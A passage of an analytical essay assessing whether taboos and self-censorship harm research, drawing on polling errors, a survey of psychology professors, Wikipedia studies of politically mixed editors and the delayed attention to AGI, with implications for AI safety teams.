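The polls understated Trump's support again in 2020. *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys* (Boyle, Dayton and colleagues, 2023) describes a second review by the pollsters' association, which ruled out reluctance to admit supporting Trump as the cause. The reviewers thought it plausible that his supporters were less willing to take part in polls at all. Refusing to take part is also a kind of silence, but distrust of pollsters could cause it even if the opinion itself were not taboo.

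In early 2017 the Pew Research Center randomly assigned members of a panel to answer by telephone or online. The method made no significant difference to what they said about Trump, but Kennedy and colleagues note that support for the conservative position on the treatment of undocumented immigrants was eight points higher online. People who would tell an interviewer that they liked Trump were apparently more careful about immigration. This fits Ngo's view that taboos distort what people hear about controversial subjects, and gives a rough estimate of the distortion's size in one case.

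### Why intellectuals were surprised

Public state polls in November 2016 showed that Trump was one state away from winning, yet published forecasts put Clinton's chances at between 71% and over 99%. The forecasters knew how many people supported Trump, but the more confident ones underestimated the chance that polls in several similar states would be wrong in the same direction, a statistical mistake that people can make without any taboo.

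The result also surprised Trump's own pollsters, who had no reason to avoid thinking he might win. It was also extremely close, with fewer than 78,000 votes out of 13.8 million deciding the three states that gave him the presidency. If those votes had gone the other way, people would now cite the election as a success for conventional opinion, although the country's political mood would have been the same.

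Ngo could answer that the real failure came earlier, when intellectuals didn't foresee that such a candidate could win nearly half the vote. A taboo might have contributed, because academics who dislike Trump's supporters will hear less from them. UnHerd reported a survey of North American academics in which 23% said openly that they would discriminate against a Trump voter for a job. A list experiment, which can detect views people conceal, put the true figure at 42%, so some academics were concealing their own intolerance. But the survey doesn't show that intolerant academics were worse at predicting elections, and nobody seems to have tested that.

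### What psychologists keep to themselves

The best measurements of self-censorship in research come from psychology. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024), in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo. In late 2021 they invited 4,603 professors at leading American universities to take a survey about ten of those conclusions, and 470 did. The professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that each conclusion was true, how reluctant they would be to share their opinion on it at a conference, and how strongly scholars should be discouraged from testing it.

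| Claim, shortened | Confidence that it is true | Reluctance to speak | Wish to discourage research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual coercion by men evolved because it gave some of them an advantage | 53 | 50 | 18 |
| Transgender identity is sometimes a product of social influence | 54 | 47 | 11 |
| Racial bias is not the main cause of higher crime rates among Black Americans | 47 | 44 | 7 |
| Biological sex is binary for the vast majority of people | 66 | 43 | 9 |
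| Academia discriminates against Black people | 59 | 42 | 6 |
| Genes explain at least 10% of the variance in race differences in intelligence scores | 29 | 40 | 23 |
| Gender bias is not the main reason for the shortage of women in science and engineering | 45 | 38 | 9 |
| The social sciences discriminate against conservatives | 52 | 35 | 6 |
| Men and women differ psychologically because of evolution | 66 | 34 | 9 |
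| Demographic diversity often makes workplaces perform worse | 21 | 26 | 9 |

The averages don't show how widely the professors disagreed. For every claim, at least one professor was certain it was true and another was certain it was false. Professors most wanted to discourage research on the claim about race and intelligence, the one closest to the material in Ngo's curriculum, but even there most did not want to discourage it.

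People who believed a claim were usually more reluctant to talk about it than people who rejected it. The exception was discrimination against Black academics, where the doubters were more reluctant. Self-censorship therefore changes how common an opinion seems. Suppose 40 out of 100 professors believe a claim and half of them keep quiet, while only a quarter of the 60 who reject it do. Twenty believers and 45 opponents speak, so a listener would put support at 31% when it is really 40%. That error could mislead a newcomer about what is worth studying, though it would hardly hide a common opinion.

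Psychology professors mostly feared other people's disapproval. They rated the risk of an attack on social media at 64 out of 100, ostracism at 55 and dismissal at 18. Tenured professors held back as much as untenured ones, probably because tenure protects their jobs but not their friendships. Caution was therefore not limited to people with little security, such as the younger researchers without savings whom Ngo worries about most.

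Their fears may be exaggerated. Professors were asked how far they would support various measures against a scholar who offered genetic explanations for differences between groups. Their average support was 11 out of 100 for shaming on social media and 6 for dismissal. They also had little respect for colleagues who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds. A few angry people can still make someone's week miserable, even if everyone else disapproves of what they are doing. But if most of the silent majority knew how tolerant their colleagues were, some would probably speak.

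The survey's obvious weakness is that about 90% of the professors invited did not answer. People who censor themselves at conferences may also avoid surveys on self-censorship, while those with a grievance may have been especially keen to reply. The survey also found reluctance to speak, but it didn't identify any discovery that psychology would have made sooner without that reluctance.

### Why scientists suppress findings

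In *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023) argue that scientists who suppress research are often trying to be kind. They may want to shield a vulnerable group from a finding that bigots could use, or warn a junior colleague away from a subject that might end a career. Others suppress research to protect themselves. Its 39 authors include Glenn Loury, who has theorised about self-censorship, and Geoffrey Miller, who attacked the AI industry at the National Conservatism Conference.

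The article cites a national survey in which 34% of American faculty said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The more often repeated figure, 91%, includes people who were only somewhat likely to censor themselves. It also covers meetings, where almost everyone holds something back, and social media.

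The economist Roland Fryer, who is Black, found no racial differences in police shootings. Colleagues told him that publishing this would ruin his career, but he published it in a leading economics journal. Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, offer the case as evidence that researchers who belong to the community they study can face the same pressure as anyone else. Nobody can count the papers that were never written because of such pressure.

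On the question most important to Ngo's claim, Clark and colleagues acknowledge in their reply that "there are no data on the costs and benefits of censorship". This admission is significant because they have spent years documenting taboos and mostly want fewer of them. Without such data, anyone who says that taboos do more or less harm than expected is guessing.

### Politically mixed teams

If taboos do harm by keeping out opinions, politically mixed teams should do better work. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), using more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on how much the editor had written for articles on American liberalism and conservatism. They measured the variance of these scores among each article's editors and used software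 to grade the article's quality.

Articles with politically mixed editors tended to get higher grades, even after allowing for length and the number of edits and editors. A one-unit rise in the variance of editors' political alignment multiplied the odds of a higher grade by almost 19 for political articles and by about 2 for articles on social issues and science.

The effect is much smaller in practice than the figure of 19 suggests, because one unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of 0.04 would improve the odds by about 12% for political articles (19 to the power of 0.04 is roughly 1.12) and by 3% or less for the others.

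An editor's score matched party preference only loosely, with a correlation of 0.35 among 28 Americans who answered a survey. Editors also choose what to work on, so good articles might attract politically mixed editors, rather than mixed editors making articles better. Still, it is plausible that political variety helps most when the subject is politics.

Shi and colleagues also examined the pages where editors argue about each article. Mixed teams argued at greater length and about a narrower range of topics, but the balance between the two sides reduced abusive outbursts. Mixed teams also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement for a neutral point of view. These rules gave people who disagreed a shared procedure for settling the argument, which researchers posting on social media don't have.

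*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compares the Wikipedias in Croatian, Serbian and related languages, and treats the political divisions among Serbian editors as a strength. On the Croatian Wikipedia, nationalist administrators gained control and for years banned people who objected to their version of history. Right-wing editors imposed this taboo, so allowing right-wing views doesn't by itself make a community more open.

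### The politics of people in AI safety

AI safety is about as politically uniform as psychology, where about 7% of the professors surveyed placed themselves to the right of the midpoint of the political scale. Most effective altruists lean left, and most of the rest are centrists, libertarians or people who don't fit the scale. LessWrong readers are more often libertarian, but few are conservative. Less is known about AI safety researchers as a separate group, though a 2024 survey by the company AE Studio found hardly any conservatives among people working on alignment.

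Such figures don't prove that anyone has been kept out, because the field recruits young graduates in a few left-leaning cities and would lean left even if every employer ignored politics. But an imbalance has consequences whatever its cause. If 5% of researchers are on the right and teams form at random, about 60% of ten-person teams will have nobody on the right (0.95 to the power of 10 is about 0.6). Such a team might not notice that its plan for persuading a Republican senator would offend her.

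This hardly matters for most technical work, because a conservative and a socialist will usually find the same mistake in a proof. The Wikipedia results suggest a small benefit from political variety even in science, but they come from encyclopaedia articles, some on subjects that divide the American public, such as evolution.

### The reluctance to discuss AGI

Ngo's strongest example of a costly taboo is academia's slowness to take AGI seriously. Talking about AGI certainly carried a social penalty. Shane Legg has recalled that when he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, respectable researchers considered such talk eccentric or worse. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known machine learning researchers, compared fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Doctoral students who heard such jokes would have learned to choose another subject.

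But researchers also had good reasons for doubt. Their predecessors had promised human-level machines within a generation, and governments cut funding in the 1970s and again around 1990 when the promises failed. Someone who dismissed AGI in 2005 may have been applying a lesson that had held for fifty years. Ordinary scepticism of this kind should fade as evidence arrives. One sign of a taboo would be a gap between what people say publicly and what they say anonymously.

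There is some evidence that AI researchers see risks they don't discuss. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Very few of these researchers wrote or spoke about it. But many people leave others to study disasters they consider unlikely.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced ChatGPT, about six months before ChatGPT's release. A narrow majority said AGI should be a significant priority for their field, and a substantial minority thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. Concern about AGI was therefore common by 2022, but many experts still disagreed when they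 could answer without consequences, so a taboo can't explain their answers.

The survey also asked respondents to guess what their colleagues thought. Michael and colleagues warn that junior researchers may avoid a subject they think is important because they wrongly believe that nobody else values it. Yet one of the respondents' largest errors was to greatly overestimate how many colleagues believed that larger versions of existing systems could solve practically any important problem in the field. If a taboo had suppressed bold claims about AI, respondents should have underestimated how common this opinion was. Only about 5% of those eligible responded, and the taboo may have weakened by the time of the survey, so this is weak evidence about 2010.

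Ridicule and honest doubt probably both delayed attention to AGI. Holden Karnofsky took eight years to go from hearing the arguments about AGI to funding work on it. If many funders and professors waited that long, the field lost a great deal of funding and research. But Karnofsky was looking for impressive endorsements, which is a sensible shortcut for a non-expert, and nobody can say how much sooner he would have acted without the ridicule.

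This taboo also had little to do with left and right, although Ngo links academia's failure over AGI to wider changes in universities. Leading computer scientists were among those who mocked AGI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was among the first academics to warn about it, even though Clark and colleagues report that suppression for moral reasons is more common in the social sciences and humanities than in science and engineering. The example supports Ngo's general claim that a field can ignore something vital because it sounds silly, but it gives little reason to think that open argument about race or immigration would have helped.

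### When hostility silences people

Rules against some kinds of speech, such as harassment, can also keep people talking. Psychology professors most feared being attacked on social media, which is itself a form of speech. In a 2017 Pew survey, 27% of Americans said they had decided not to post something after seeing other people harassed online. In 2021 Nature surveyed 321 scientists who had discussed Covid publicly, and about 15% had received death threats. Those attacked most often were also the most likely to say the experience had made them less willing to speak to the media.

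Abuse of this kind is far worse than anything Ngo posted. The worry about him was that researchers from groups he seemed hostile to would stay away. Ngo guessed that Irving would describe the decision as an attempt to create a comfortable place to work, which is a legitimate aim. A researcher who expects contempt from a colleague may share fewer half-formed ideas, and a theory group depends on such ideas. There is also some evidence that recruits might object. Surveys cited by Clark and colleagues found that 43% of doctoral students in America, Britain and Canada supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings, compared with 9% to 25% of academics.

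However, willingness to sign a petition doesn't show that someone would turn down a job, and conservatives can leave a field too. Clark and colleagues suggest that people who feel censored may quit, which would make those who remain more alike. No study seems to have compared how many researchers a field loses to hostility and to restrictions meant to prevent that hostility, so each side can cite only the people it fears losing.

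Reducing one of these dangers does not always increase the other. A rule against insulting colleagues protects both people with unpopular findings and people from unpopular groups, while a rule against stating the findings protects only the second group. Some findings are still dangerous enough to justify silence, and Clark and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to weigh the harm before publishing work that raises the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war. AI safety researchers already withhold some details that could help people build weapons. This differs from a taboo in the strict sense because the researchers have examined the evidence and can explain the danger.

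### Where the cost falls

Technical AI research probably loses the least from taboos. None of the ten claims that psychologists avoid would help interpret a neural network. If Ngo is right that the same principles govern societies and AI systems, taboos could matter more to technical work, but he has yet to show a technical result that depended on a taboo political claim. The more serious risk for technical work is losing a talented person, whether Ngo or a recruit who doesn't want to work with him.

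Taboos do more harm to strategy research, because it depends on judging companies, governments and history. The delay over AGI and Ngo's reluctance to doubt Sam Altman are both examples. The harm from avoiding colonial history is harder to judge. Ngo may be right that a franker study of conquest would yield new ideas, but someone would have to write one to show this.

Taboos probably do the most harm when researchers try to understand politics itself. Political variety among Wikipedia's editors made the most difference to its political articles, and voters disguised their opinions more on immigration than on Trump. If an institute's staff all vote the same way, they will misjudge the other party more often than they realise. Much of this is easy to remedy, though, because anonymous polls and conservative advisers can supply views that colleagues don't express.

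Researchers could measure this harm directly by asking politically mixed and politically uniform AI safety teams to predict the same events, then scoring both after a year. The events could include which Republican senators will back a testing bill or how voters' trust in AI companies will change. If the uniform teams did much worse, that would be the quantitative evidence that Ngo's claim lacks. The teams should also write down beforehand how large they expect the difference in scores to be, since Ngo claims that the harm is greater than people expect.
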